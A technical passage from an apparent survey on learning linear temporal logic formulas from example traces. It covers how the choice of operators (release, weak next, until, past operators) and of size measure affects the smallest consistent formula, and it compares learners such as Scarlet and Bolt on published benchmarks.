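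Without release, the smallest consistent formulas are p ∨ X q and p ∨ G q, with four nodes each. Neither expresses the rule about the alarm. The formula p ∨ G q wrongly rejects the trace {q}{p,q}{}, in which someone acknowledges the alarm at step 1 and it then stops. The formula p ∨ X q wrongly accepts {q}{q}{}, in which the alarm stops at step 2 with no acknowledgement. The formula ¬(¬p U ¬q) classifies both traces correctly, but it has six nodes.

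Adding release makes no difference in the four-trace sample from the introduction, where p U q was the smallest consistent formula. It gives two new candidates of size 3, but p R q requires q at step 0, so it rejects the positive trace {p}{p}{q}, and q R p requires p at step 0, so it rejects the positive trace {q}{}{}. This leaves p U q as the only smallest consistent formula. Adding weak until would create a tie, because p W q also classifies all four traces correctly.

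The definition of release also limits how much larger the smallest formula can get without it. If the smallest formula with release allowed has m tree nodes and uses release r times, replacing each release with its definition gives a consistent formula with at most m + 3r nodes. A learner without release therefore never has to search beyond that size, although it may find an unrelated formula first, as it does with the alarm.

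### Negation only on propositions

These counts assume that ¬ may stand in front of any subformula. Some learners allow it only in front of propositions, a restriction known as negation normal form (NNF). To convert a formula to NNF, one moves each ¬ inwards and replaces every operator it passes with that operator's dual:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| ¬(φ ∧ ψ) | ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ |
| ¬F φ | G ¬φ |
| ¬(φ U ψ) | ¬φ R ¬ψ |
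| ¬X φ on a lasso | X ¬φ |
| ¬X φ on a finite trace | N ¬φ |

The conversion works only if the learner has the dual of every operator, so a learner with U also needs release. Weak until can replace release, since ¬(φ U ψ) is equivalent to ¬ψ W (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), but that form writes ψ twice.

On lassos, an NNF learner with neither of these operators and no G can't express G p at any size. Whenever a formula built from literals with ∧, ∨, X, F and U is true on an infinite trace, some finite prefix of the trace already guarantees it, but no finite prefix can guarantee that p holds forever. With G but without release, the learner can still express ¬(p U q) as G ¬q ∨ (¬q U (¬p ∧ ¬q)). That formula has 12 tree nodes if each ¬ counts, while ¬(p U q) has 4.

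Camacho and McIlraith search only for formulas in NNF, so they include both release and weak next. In one of their tests, the learner repeatedly proposed a formula and received a counterexample until it identified the target. It needed six examples and 0.3 seconds for p R q, and seven examples and 0.2 seconds for p U q. Release was about as easy to learn as "until" when it had its own label. They did not repeat the test without that label, so they did not measure how much it saves.

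**Implication as hidden negation.** Roy and Huang allow ¬ only on propositions and have no release, but they do have implication. Since φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ, an implication negates its left side however complex that side is. Their learner can express ¬(p U q) as

(p U q) → G ¬q

The implication (p U q) → G ¬q is equivalent to ¬(p U q). If p U q is true, q holds at some step, so G ¬q is false and the implication fails. If p U q is false, the implication holds. The optional NNF constraint in ATLAS also allows this formula, because it restricts only the ¬ nodes. A user who wants true NNF there has to forbid implication as well, and then needs larger formulas for some properties because release is missing.

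### Strong and weak next

On finite traces, NNF without weak next makes some properties impossible to express, not just longer to write. For example, suppose the only positive trace is {p} and the only negative trace is {p}{p}. If ¬ can be applied to any subformula, ¬X p separates them, because only the negative trace has a next step with p. No formula built from literals with ∧, ∨, X, F, G, U and R separates them.

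To see why, consider traces that repeat a single state. Every formula of this kind that is true on the one-step trace is also true on all longer ones. This holds for literals, and ∧ and ∨ preserve it. It holds trivially for X φ, which is false on the one-step trace. On that trace, F φ and G φ have the value of φ, while φ U ψ and φ R ψ have the value of ψ. If the formula is true on the one-step trace, then so is φ or ψ respectively. By induction, that subformula is true on repetitions of every length, which makes the whole formula true on them too.

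*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarlet, a learner with such a grammar: literals, ∧, ∨, X, F and G. Taken literally, this grammar has no formula that separates these two traces. The paper also defines a shorthand, "last", as ¬X true, which holds only at the final step. This formula separates the traces, but it negates a temporal formula, which the grammar doesn't allow.

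The problem arises only if a positive trace is a proper prefix of a negative one. If two traces differ at a step they both have, a literal with enough X operators in front can always separate them. Bathie and colleagues generate the traces for each benchmark task at a fixed length, so the problem can't arise in those tasks.

The choice between the two operators also affects how a learned rule applies at the end of a log. The rule "every request gets a reply at the next step" can be written as G(request → X reply) or G(request → N reply). If a log stops right after a request, the first formula rejects it and the second accepts it. If the learner has both operators, each formula has five nodes. Without weak next, the second becomes G(request → ¬X¬reply), which has seven, so minimising size favours the stricter first formula. On lassos the two operators mean the same thing, so leaving one out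 does not make formulas larger.

### Counting a negated proposition as one node

Learners that keep negation on propositions often count ¬p as a single leaf. This favours formulas with the negation pushed inwards:

| Formula | Size if ¬ is a node | Size if ¬p is a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| ¬(p U q) | 4 | 4 |
| ¬p R ¬q | 5 | 3 |
| p → q | 3 | 3 |
| ¬p ∨ q | 4 | 3 |
| ¬F p | 3 | 3 |
| G ¬p | 3 | 2 |

The two formulas in each pair are equivalent. The release formula ¬p R ¬q is larger than ¬(p U q) when ¬ counts as a node, because it has two negations instead of one, but it is smaller when ¬p counts as a leaf.

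Camacho and McIlraith write that conversion to NNF preserves the size of a formula, which is true if negations don't count at all. Under their own convention, which counts each literal as one node, conversion never increases tree size if all the duals are available, because each operator turns into one other operator. If every ¬ counts as a node, conversion can increase tree size, as the first pair shows.

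The leaf convention also makes implication redundant for a learner that has every dual and counts tree nodes, because φ → ψ can be rewritten as the disjunction of ψ and the NNF of ¬φ, which has no more nodes. DAG size, which counts distinct subformulas, can roughly double if φ occurs both with and without a negation, because the NNF of the whole formula then contains two versions of φ that share few nodes.

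Whether ¬ counts as a node can change which formulas tie for smallest. Suppose the positive trace is {}{} and the negative one is {}{p}. If ¬ is a node, four formulas tie at size 3: G ¬p, ¬F p, X ¬p and ¬X p. If ¬p is a leaf, only G ¬p and X ¬p tie, at size 2. The formula ¬F p is equivalent to G ¬p, but ¬X p is not equivalent to either remaining formula. It is true when p doesn't hold at the next step or there is no next step, so it is true on the one-step trace {p}, where G ¬p and X ¬p are false.

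### Which conventions the tools follow

The table lists the conventions of seven learners. Bolt's row gives the operators of the logic that Bathie and colleagues define for it.

| Learner | Temporal operators | Other binary operators | Constants | Negation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neider and Gavran | X, F, G, U | ∧, ∨, → | none; true is short for p ∨ ¬p | anywhere, one node | distinct subformulas |
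| Camacho and McIlraith | X, N, F, G, U, R | ∧, ∨ | no node type for them | propositions only, ¬p is one node | tree nodes by definition, but shared parts count once in their tests |
| Scarlet | X, F, G | ∧, ∨ | none; true is short for p ∨ ¬p | propositions only | tree nodes, minimum not guaranteed |
| GPU learner | X, F, G, U | ∧, ∨ | none; true costs 4 | anywhere, one node | tree nodes, or weights |
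| ATLAS | X, F, G, U | ∧, ∨, → | none | anywhere, one node; NNF optional | edges of the DAG |
| Bolt | X, U, with N, F, G and R as shortcuts | ∧, ∨ | in the logic, but the search starts from propositions | anywhere | tree nodes |
| Roy and Huang | X, F, G, U | ∧, ∨, → | as abbreviations only | propositions only, ¬p is one leaf | tree nodes, with a limit on depth |

(Bathie and colleagues print the shortcut for φ R ψ as ¬ψ U ¬φ, which lacks the outer negation and reverses the arguments.)

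The same property can have different sizes in these tools. The rule about the alarm, p R q, has size 3 for Camacho and McIlraith. Written as ¬(¬p U ¬q), it has size 6 for Neider and Gavran and for the GPU learner, and size 5 in ATLAS, which counts edges. Roy and Huang's learner can't use that form, but it can write (¬p U ¬q) → G q, which also has size 6 because each negated proposition is a leaf.

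Published comparisons of formula size include the effects of these differences in operators. Bathie and colleagues report that, on the tasks both tools can handle, the GPU learner's formulas were on average 1.09 times as large as the smallest known ones, while Bolt's were 1.02 times as large. The GPU learner has fewer operators, but it also splits large samples, which lengthens formulas, so the two ratios are not enough to determine how much of the gap is due to the missing operators.

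## What happens when until is left out?

Leaving out "until" is a bigger loss than leaving out release or implication, because no combination of X, F, G and the Boolean operators is equivalent to p U q on traces of every length. The traces in any one sample have a maximum length, so a formula without "until" can be equivalent to p U q on all of them. That formula grows with the maximum length, so the learner often returns a smaller one with a different meaning. Of the seven learners in the table above, only Scarlet lacks "until".

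### Why X, F and G cannot define until

Pick a number n and take two lassos that run round the same loop from different starting points:

- positive: n steps of {p}, then {q}, then n steps of {p}, then {}, and so on forever
- negative: n steps of {p}, then {}, then n steps of {p}, then {q}, and so on forever

The first trace satisfies p U q. The second does not, because p fails before q arrives.

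In a formula without "until", any subformula F φ or G φ has the same value at every step of both traces, because every state of the loop keeps coming back. We can therefore replace it with "true" or "false", which leaves a Boolean combination of statements about p and q at fixed steps. If the formula nests fewer than n copies of X, those steps are all among steps 0 to n − 1, where both traces have {p}. The formula then has the same value on both traces, while p U q does not. Since n can be as large as we like, every formula without "until" fails to match p U q on some pair of this kind.

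Taken as a sample, the pair also shows that leaving out "until" can increase the size of the smallest consistent formula without limit. That formula is q with n copies of X in front, which has n + 1 nodes under both tree size and DAG size, whereas three nodes are enough for every n when "until" is allowed.

Proofs of this kind often use a game, as *Effective Characterizations of Simple Fragments of Temporal Logic Using Carton--Michel Automata* (2013) does for fragments built from X and F. One player, Spoiler, tries to reveal a difference between two traces with moves that correspond to the allowed operators, and the other, Duplicator, tries to copy each move on the other trace. On the two lassos, Duplicator can answer any jump to a later step by going to the same point of the loop, which leaves two identical traces, so Spoiler can win only by taking n single steps in a row.

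The survey *Logic Meets Algebra* reports two classical results on how much "until" adds. Kamp showed that with "until", temporal logic can express everything first-order logic can about the ordered steps of a trace. Etessami and Wilke ranked formulas by how deeply they nest "until" and its past counterpart "since", and proved that this hierarchy is infinite. So a learner that allows "until" but limits its nesting also cannot express some properties, however large the formula.

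### Unrolling until

The formula p U q is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and p U q is true at the next step. *A Hierarchical Analysis of Propositional Temporal Logic Based on Intervals* uses this rule to remove "until" from formulas, with the extra condition that q does eventually happen. On traces of at most L steps, a learner can apply the rule L − 1 times and stop with a plain q:

q ∨ (p ∧ X(q ∨ (p ∧ X(… q))))

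Each application adds q, ∨, p, ∧ and X to the tree, so the tree size is 5(L − 1) + 1. The DAG keeps one copy each of p and q and adds three nodes per application, so its size is 3(L − 1) + 2 for L of at least 2. The same formula works on lassos with at most L stored steps, because if q ever holds, it first holds at one of those steps.

For longer traces, a formula with a smaller DAG exists. It uses the doubling trick with which the GPU learner evaluates "until". Let a₁ be p and b₁ be q, and for d = 1, 2, 4 and so on let

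b<sub>2d</sub> = b<sub>d</sub> ∨ (a<sub>d</sub> ∧ X<sup>d</sup> b<sub>d</sub>)

a<sub>2d</sub> = a<sub>d</sub> ∧ X<sup>d</sup> a<sub>d</sub>

where X<sup>d</sup> stands for d copies of X. Then b<sub>L</sub> is equivalent to p U q on traces of up to L steps. The sizes compare as follows:

| Longest trace | Step by step: tree size | Step by step: DAG size | Doubling: tree size | Doubling: DAG size |
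|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| 8 | 36 | 23 | 57 | 20 |
| 16 | 76 | 47 | 151 | 35 |
| 64 | 316 | 191 | 943 | 113 |

From eight steps on, the smallest known way to imitate "until" depends on whether size is measured by tree or by DAG. Even smaller formulas may exist for long traces, but both versions are already far too large for an exhaustive search to find.

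### A sample that forces the longer formula

For two-step traces, five examples are enough to make a learner pay the full price:

| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| {q}{} | positive |
| {p,q}{} | positive |
| {p}{q} | positive |
| {}{q} | negative |
| {p}{} | negative |

With "until", p U q is the smallest consistent formula. Without it, no consistent formula is smaller under either measure than the unrolled form q ∨ (p ∧ X q), which has six tree nodes and five distinct subformulas.

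A consistent formula must mention both p and q, because {p}{q} and {}{q} differ only in p, while {p,q}{} and {p}{} differ only in q. It also needs a temporal operator, because {p}{q} and {p}{} begin with the same state.

A temporal operator at the top doesn't help. X ψ ignores step 0, so it can't distinguish {q}{} from {p}{}, which differ only there. If F ψ is consistent, ψ must be false at every step of both negative traces, including the last, where the states are {q} and {}. The positive traces end in the same two states, so ψ is false there too and must be true at step 0. ψ is therefore already consistent without the F. The argument for G is the same with true and false exchanged, and a ¬ at the top only swaps the two labels.

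Finally, the formula cannot use p and q just once each. If it did, a single binary operator would join a part about p to a part about q. In {p,q}{}, {p}{q} and {p}{}, p is true at step 0 only, so the part about p has the same value on all three. The part about q must then have one value on {p,q}{} and {p}{q}, where q holds only at step 0 or only at step 1, and the opposite value on {p}{}, where q never holds. But p never holds in {q}{} or {}{q}, so these two traces get the same result, although one is positive and the other negative.

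So the formula needs at least three leaves, two binary operators and a temporal operator, which makes six tree nodes. The DAG needs the same operators but only two propositions, which makes five nodes.

Several formulas tie at this size, twice the size of p U q, among them (p ∨ q) ∧ F q. This formula and the unrolled form, q ∨ (p ∧ X q), are equivalent to p U q on two-step traces but not on longer ones. The trace {p}{p}{q} satisfies p U q but not the unrolled form, and {p}{}{q} satisfies (p ∨ q) ∧ F q but not p U q.

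### Samples with a cheaper way out

Most samples contain too few traces to rule out every formula smaller than the unrolled one. In the four-trace sample from the introduction, unrolling p U q for three steps takes 11 nodes. The formula q ∨ G(p ∨ q), from the discussion of operator weights, separates the same traces with six nodes, although it has a different meaning.

Leaving out "until" does not always make the smallest formula larger. For example, if the sample consists only of {p}{p}{q} and {p}{p}{}, the formula F q is smallest with or without "until".

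### How Scarlet searches

Raha, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, describe how Scarlet uses the smaller operator set to search faster. It first lists what they call directed formulas, which require certain things to happen in a fixed order. For example,

F((p ∧ q) ∧ F X X ¬p)

requires a step with both p and q, and a step without p at least two steps later. Each requirement is a conjunction of literals. Between one requirement and the next, the formula fixes either the exact number of steps or a minimum number. Directed formulas use only X, F, ∧ and literals.

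Scarlet can check a longer directed formula without evaluating it from scratch, because it stores, for each directed formula and each trace, the steps at which the last requirement can be met. On the trace {p}{p}{q}{}{q}, it stores steps 0 and 1 for F p. To add "q exactly one step later", it looks for q right after those steps and finds step 2, which gives F(p ∧ X q). To add "q at least one step later", it finds steps 2 and 4, which gives F(p ∧ F X q). If it finds no such step, the trace does not satisfy the longer formula.

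It can also make a formula wider by merging two formulas of the same shape, so that each place in the sequence has the requirements of both. (As printed, the rule for this step keeps the stored steps that the two formulas have in common. On {p}{q}{r} it would accept F((p ∧ q) ∧ F X r), although p and q are never true together.)

Scarlet orders its search by the number of requirements (length) and the largest number of literals in any of them (width), not by the number of nodes. It begins with length 1 and width 1, then increases the sum of the two. It therefore tries X X X X X X X p, which has eight nodes, before p ∧ q, which has three nodes but width 2. As a result, the first consistent formula it finds is often not the smallest. Scarlet keeps that formula and continues searching, looking only at formulas smaller than the best so far. An algorithm whose answer improves as it runs is called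 an anytime algorithm.

Scarlet gets formulas with G by swapping the positive and negative traces, finding directed formulas for the swapped sample and negating them. The negation turns F into G and ∧ into ∨, and it turns X φ into "this is the last step, or X ¬φ". This test for the last step lets Scarlet separate {p} from {p}{p}, which the grammar in the previous section cannot do.

A second stage joins the formulas with ∧ and ∨. Scarlet scores each formula by dividing the number of traces it classifies correctly by roughly the square root of its size. It tries joining each of the five highest-scoring formulas to every other formula in the collection and keeps the results that improve the score. It repeats this until it finds a consistent formula or nothing improves. Raha and colleagues also tried decision trees, which are sure to find a combination if there is one, but the trees were slower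 and gave formulas too large to be useful as explanations.

Their running example is a robot that empties wastebins. In the positive trace it visits the office and then the container. One negative trace has them in the wrong order, and in the other two the robot crosses a wet area. The two stages together give

F(office ∧ F X container) ∧ G ¬wet

This formula describes the task well, but it is not the smallest one for those four traces. The robot reaches the office at step 4 in the positive trace and later in all the negative ones, so X X X X office separates the positive trace from the negative ones with five nodes, about half as many. It is also a directed formula of length 1 and width 1. With more positive traces, a learner could no longer rely on arrival time.

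### What Scarlet guarantees

Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from X, F, ∧, ∨ and literals is equivalent to a Boolean combination of directed formulas, and likewise with G in place of F. The rewriting can make formulas larger. For example, F(r ∧ (F p ∧ F q)) doesn't say whether p or q comes first, so it is not directed. Scarlet has to cover both orders:

F(r ∧ F(p ∧ F q)) ∨ F(r ∧ F(q ∧ F p))

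This has 17 tree nodes, compared with 8 for the original.

The fragment excludes formulas that nest F and G, such as G(request → F reply), one of the most common requirements in practice. Scarlet is sure to find a consistent formula if one exists without such nesting. One nearly always does, because Scarlet can fall back on memorising single steps with X.

According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet's final output is minimal within the directed fragment if the search runs to the end. This guarantee does not cover formulas with "until" or with F inside G. It also cannot extend to arbitrary combinations, because the second stage is greedy, and Raha and colleagues leave open how far its result can be from the best combination.

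### Tests without until

Raha and colleagues compared Scarlet with Neider and Gavran's Flie and with a modified version of SySLite, a program that lists formulas. They turned off "until" in both tools because it would only have slowed them down. The tests therefore measure how well Scarlet searches, but not what it loses by lacking "until".

The experiment used 256 samples generated from eight common patterns. Each sample had 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 steps. A formula much smaller than the original pattern can often separate traces drawn at random, so each pattern was converted into an automaton, and the accepted and rejected traces were taken from that. The time limit was 900 seconds.

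| | Scarlet | SySLite (modified) | Flie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that ran out of time | 13 | 36 | 85 |
| Average size where all three finished | 3.21 | 3.07 | 3.07 |

Scarlet was faster than Flie on every sample and faster than SySLite on all but eight. All three programs finished on 170 samples. Their formulas were the same size on 150 of these, and Scarlet's were larger on the other 20. The restriction to Boolean combinations of directed formulas therefore usually did not increase formula size here, but the formulas were small and the patterns did not contain "until".

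Search order matters more for larger targets. The formulas F a ∧ F b ∧ F c and F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) both have eight nodes, but Scarlet could learn the first from samples of up to 50,000 traces and failed on the second with 6,000 or more. The first combines three directed formulas of length 1, while the second is a single directed formula of length 3, which comes later in the search.

Scarlet returned a formula on every sample in these tests, even when it ran out of time. For the target F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₅, it found that formula after 0.7 seconds on average, then kept looking for a smaller one until the 900-second limit. On the 243 samples where the search finished within the limit, it found its final formula after 10.8 seconds on average and stopped after about 25 seconds.

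### Tasks generated with until

The benchmarks by Bathie and colleagues include the Ordered Sequence family, whose traces are generated from formulas of the form a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)). Scarlet can express these formulas only by unrolling them. The table compares Scarlet with Bolt, which has "until", on this family and, for contrast, on the Subword and Subset tasks from the earlier comparison. The size ratio and time limit are the same as in that comparison.

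| Tasks | Generating formula | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt | Scarlet's size ratio | Bolt's size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Sequence | a₀ U (a₁ U …) | 1,188 of 2,160 | 2,160 of 2,160 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Subword | F(a₀ ∧ X F(a₁ ∧ …)) | 532 of 1,256 | 1,182 of 1,256 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| Subset | F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ … | 1,304 of 1,800 | 1,082 of 1,800 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

A ratio of 1.70 is much too low for unrolled formulas. With three propositions, the generating formula has five nodes, and 1.70 times that is between eight and nine. The traces in these benchmarks have 16, 32 or 64 steps, and unrolling a single "until" for 16 steps takes 76 nodes. So when Scarlet solved a task, it must usually have found some other formula that happens to separate the traces. Some samples have only five positive and five negative traces, so many different formulas could separate them. Bathie and colleagues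 did not test whether the learned formulas classify new traces correctly.

The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the missing operator, because Scarlet's formula at the end of the 60 seconds may be larger than the smallest one in its own fragment. The Subword tasks suggest that this excess is considerable. Their generating formulas are directed, so Scarlet can express them without rewriting, yet its formulas were 1.43 times as large as the smallest known ones. Even this figure may include some effect of the operators, since the smallest known formula for a Subword task could contain "until". A cleaner test would run one program twice on the same tasks, with and without "until", and let both searches finish.

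Scarlet did better than Bolt on the Subset tasks, which suit Scarlet's search order because every F a<sub>i</sub> is in the first batch and the second stage only has to join them. Including "until" probably didn't cause Bolt's weaker results, because the GPU learner also includes it and solved 1,174 of the 1,200 Subset tasks that it can handle, compared with 710 for Bolt.

### When no consistent formula exists

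A learner without "until" but with X, ∧, ∨ and literals nearly always has a consistent formula, as the unrolling suggests. Smaller operator sets can leave none at all. Suppose the learner has only X and ∧, and the sample is

- positive: {p}{q} and {q}{p}
- negative: {p}{p} and {q}{q}

A formula built from p and q with X and ∧ requires particular propositions to be true at particular steps. No proposition is true at the same step in both positive traces, so every such formula is false on at least one of them. If ∨ is also allowed, (p ∧ X q) ∨ (q ∧ X p) solves the problem.

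With both ∧ and ∨, the learner can use the overfitting construction from the introduction. It can even write out every positive trace in full and join the descriptions with ∨. If exactly one proposition is true at each step, the trace {p}{p}{q} becomes p ∧ X(p ∧ X q). For traces of equal length, the whole formula has fewer than three nodes per step of the positive traces. This formula is useless as an explanation because it accepts only the given positive traces and their extensions. But it shows that the smallest formula grows at most linearly with the sample.

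### How large the smallest formula can get

Other operator sets have a much weaker limit. If n is the total number of stored steps in the sample, the replacement argument by Bordais and Neider (see the comparison of tree size and DAG size) limits the smallest formula in any fragment to 2<sup>n</sup> distinct subformulas, one for each set of stored steps at which a formula can be true. For tree size, the argument only gives a limit of 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> − 1.

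In most cases the bound is very loose. For the five two-step traces above it is 1,024, while the smallest formula without "until" has five distinct subformulas. But Bordais and Neider also show that for some fragments, there are samples with k stored steps whose smallest consistent formula is larger than 2<sup>√k</sup>. These fragments have X but no "until", no negation, and at most one of ∧ and ∨.

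The construction for ∧ uses traces in which q is true at every m-th step and p at all the others. Each of the first few primes m gives one positive trace, which is {p}{q} forever for m = 2, {p}{p}{q} forever for m = 3, and so on. The only negative trace is {p}{p}{p}{q} forever. One more positive trace starts with {p}{q} and then continues like the negative one.

The proof rules out every operator except X as a useful top operator:

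- **F and G:** The last positive trace and the negative trace run through the same loop, so F φ and G φ have the same value on both.
- **Conjunction:** If φ ∧ ψ is consistent, both parts accept all the positive traces and at least one of them rejects the negative trace. That part is a smaller consistent formula.
- **X:** This moves all the traces forward by one step.

The learner can therefore only move forward until a single proposition separates the traces. This first happens when q is true in all the positive traces at once, which takes as many steps as the product of the primes. With 2 and 3, the smallest formula is X X X X X q, with six nodes. After that the numbers grow quickly:

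| Primes | Stored steps in the sample | Smallest formula with X, F, G and ∧ | A consistent formula with X and ∨ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 20 | 30 | 9 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 38 | 2,310 | 19 |
| the first ten | 139 | 6,469,693,230 | 47 |

The last column shows the effect of adding ∨. The formula no longer has to reach a step where all the positive traces have q. For example, with the primes 2, 3 and 5, X(q ∨ X(q ∨ X X q)) accepts a trace if q is true at step 1, 2 or 4. Each positive trace has q at one of these steps, and the negative trace has it at none of them. This sample is easy for a learner with ∨ but not ∧, but Bordais and Neider obtain a hard one for it by swapping the positive traces with the negative ones and exchanging the two propositions.

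A gap remains between 2<sup>√k</sup> and the upper bound of 2<sup>k</sup>. For modal logic, where the examples are graphs instead of traces, Bordais and Neider get closer by showing that some fragments need formulas of size 2<sup>k/25</sup>.

The hard samples depend on infinite traces. On finite traces, X can't look past the last step, so a long enough chain of X operators is false. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, prove that on finite traces, within any fragment built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ without negation, if a consistent formula exists, there is one whose tree size is polynomial in the size of the sample. The choice of operators also determines whether a finite sample can single out one formula, which *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* studies.

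### Finding the smallest formula is still hard

Removing "until" doesn't make the smallest formula easy to find. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, gave the first NP-completeness proofs, for three fragments without "until". Bordais, Neider and Roy, in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, show that the problem remains NP-complete even if the learner has only one binary operator, whichever it is. If the number of Boolean binary operators is limited to a fixed amount and binary temporal operators are excluded, the problem can be solved in logarithmic space, and therefore in polynomial time.

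Settling for a nearly minimal formula helps in some fragments. With only X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a formula at most three times the size of the smallest. With only F and ∧, and no limit on the number of propositions, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below about the natural logarithm of the number of traces, unless P = NP.

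## What changes when past operators are allowed?

Past operators refer to earlier steps in a trace. If a learner already has "next" and "until" and evaluates formulas at the first step, adding past operators does not let it express any new property, because every formula that uses them has an equivalent with only future operators. The learner may still find a smaller formula, and how much smaller depends on which future operators it already had. None of the seven learners in the earlier table has past operators.

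There are four common ones:

- Y φ ("yesterday") is true at a step if there is a previous step and φ is true there.
- O φ ("once") is true if φ is true now or at some earlier step.
- H φ ("historically") is true if φ is true now and at every earlier step.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true now or at some earlier step, and φ is true at every step after that one, up to and including now.

On the five-step trace from the introduction they have these values:

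| Formula | Step 0 {p} | Step 1 {p} | Step 2 {q} | Step 3 {} | Step 4 {q} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| O q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H p | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q S p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At step 2, q S p is true because p was true at step 1 and q is true at the only step since then. At step 3, the formula is false because q is false.

### Judging at the last step or at the first

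A pure-past formula has no future operators. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so Y φ is false, O φ and H φ have the value of φ, and φ S ψ has the value of ψ. Pure-past formulas are therefore useful on finite traces when evaluated at the last step. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example goal ∧ H safe, for a plan that reaches its goal and obeys a safety rule throughout. This formula has four nodes. The same property, written with future operators and evaluated at the first step, is G(safe ∧ F goal), which has five nodes.

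In the other setting, formulas can combine past and future operators, and the learner evaluates them at step 0, as in the earlier sections. A past operator then makes a difference only inside a future operator that moves evaluation to a later step. In X H p, for example, X moves evaluation to step 1 and H looks back from there, so the formula means p is true at steps 0 and 1.

At the start of a trace, X H p and p ∧ X p both mean that p holds at steps 0 and 1. Without past operators, p ∧ X p is the smallest formula consistent with the sample that has {p}{p}{} as its positive trace and {p}{}{} and {}{p}{} as its negative ones. It has four tree nodes and three distinct subformulas, while X H p has three of each. When past operators are allowed, a learner that counts tree nodes returns X H p, the only consistent formula of size 3. If the learner counts distinct subformulas instead, the two formulas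 tie. The difference in size grows with the number of steps. To express "p holds at steps 0 to k", k copies of X followed by H p use k + 2 nodes. For k = 10 this is 12 nodes, while the nested form without H has 31 tree nodes or 21 distinct subformulas.

A different size measure reverses the ranking. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026), which is about turning formulas into automata, counts only the distinct subformulas that are atomic or have a temporal operator at the top. Boolean connectives don't add to the size, so p ∧ X p has size 2 and X H p has size 3.

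The formulas p ∧ X p and X H p are guaranteed to agree only at step 0. At step 1 of {}{p}{p}, p ∧ X p is true but X H p is false, because p was false at step 0. A program that simplifies formulas therefore must not replace one with the other inside a larger formula. *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) calls agreement at step 0 initial equivalence. Observational equivalence is still safe for discarding formulas because it compares their values at every step.

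One of their examples of initial equivalence bears on learners without "until". At step 0, p U q is equivalent to

F(q ∧ H(p ∨ q))

Adding H to a learner limited to X, F and G lets it express p U q as F(q ∧ H(p ∨ q)). If some step has q and every step up to it has p or q, then p must hold at every step before the first q. The formula has seven tree nodes, a little over twice as many as p U q, and six distinct subformulas. Its size doesn't depend on the length of the traces, whereas unrolling "until" took 76 tree nodes for 16 steps.

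On a lasso, a formula with past operators can have different values each time the trace returns to the same stored step. For example, on the trace {p} followed by {q}{} forever, Y p is true at step 1 and false at step 3, although both are the same stored step. A table with one column per stored step is therefore not enough, and a learner has to add columns for further passes through the loop until the values stop changing from one pass to the next.

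### Reversing the traces

On finite traces, each future operator is the mirror image of a past one: X of Y, F of O, G of H and U of S. Let φ′ be φ with every temporal operator replaced by its mirror image. Reversing a trace with n steps moves step i to step n − 1 − i. Then φ is true at step i of the original trace exactly when φ′ is true at step n − 1 − i of the reversed trace.

The proof is by induction on the size of the formula. A proposition has the same value at both steps because they hold the same state, and Boolean operators preserve the claim. There are two temporal cases to check:

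- **Next:** X φ is true at step i if step i + 1 exists and φ is true there. In the reversed trace, that step comes immediately before step n − 1 − i, so Y φ′ is true. If i is the last step, its mirror image is step 0, where Y φ′ is false, as X φ was.
- **Until:** φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true from i to j − 1. In the reversed trace, ψ′ is true at the earlier step n − 1 − j, and φ′ is true at every step after it up to n − 1 − i. This is the definition of φ′ S ψ′.

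The claim also holds for F and G, because they can be written with "until" and ¬. For i = 0, the claim is that a trace satisfies φ at its first step exactly when the reversed trace satisfies φ′ at its last. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) states this as a theorem.

Swapping future and past operators changes a formula's labels but not its shape. Tree size, DAG size, the number of edges and temporal depth all stay the same, and so does a weighted size if mirrored operators have equal weights. The smallest pure-past formula for a sample is therefore the same size as the smallest pure-future formula for the reversed sample. A learner for future operators can also be used to learn pure-past formulas, by reversing the traces before running it and swapping the operators in its answer.

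For a single sample, the two directions can give different sizes. Let the positive trace be {}{}{p} and the negative trace {}{p}{}. Judged at the last step, the formula p separates them with one node. Judged at the first step, no future formula with one or two nodes works:

- p, and therefore also ¬p, has the same value on both traces.
- F p is true on both, and G p is false on both.
- X p accepts the negative trace and rejects the positive one.

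Five formulas tie at size 3: X X p, X ¬p, ¬X p, F G p and G F p. If we reverse both traces, the smallest future formula has one node and the smallest pure-past formula has three.

Switching from future to past operators can make the smallest formula larger or smaller, but adding past operators to the future ones can never make it larger if formulas are still evaluated at step 0.

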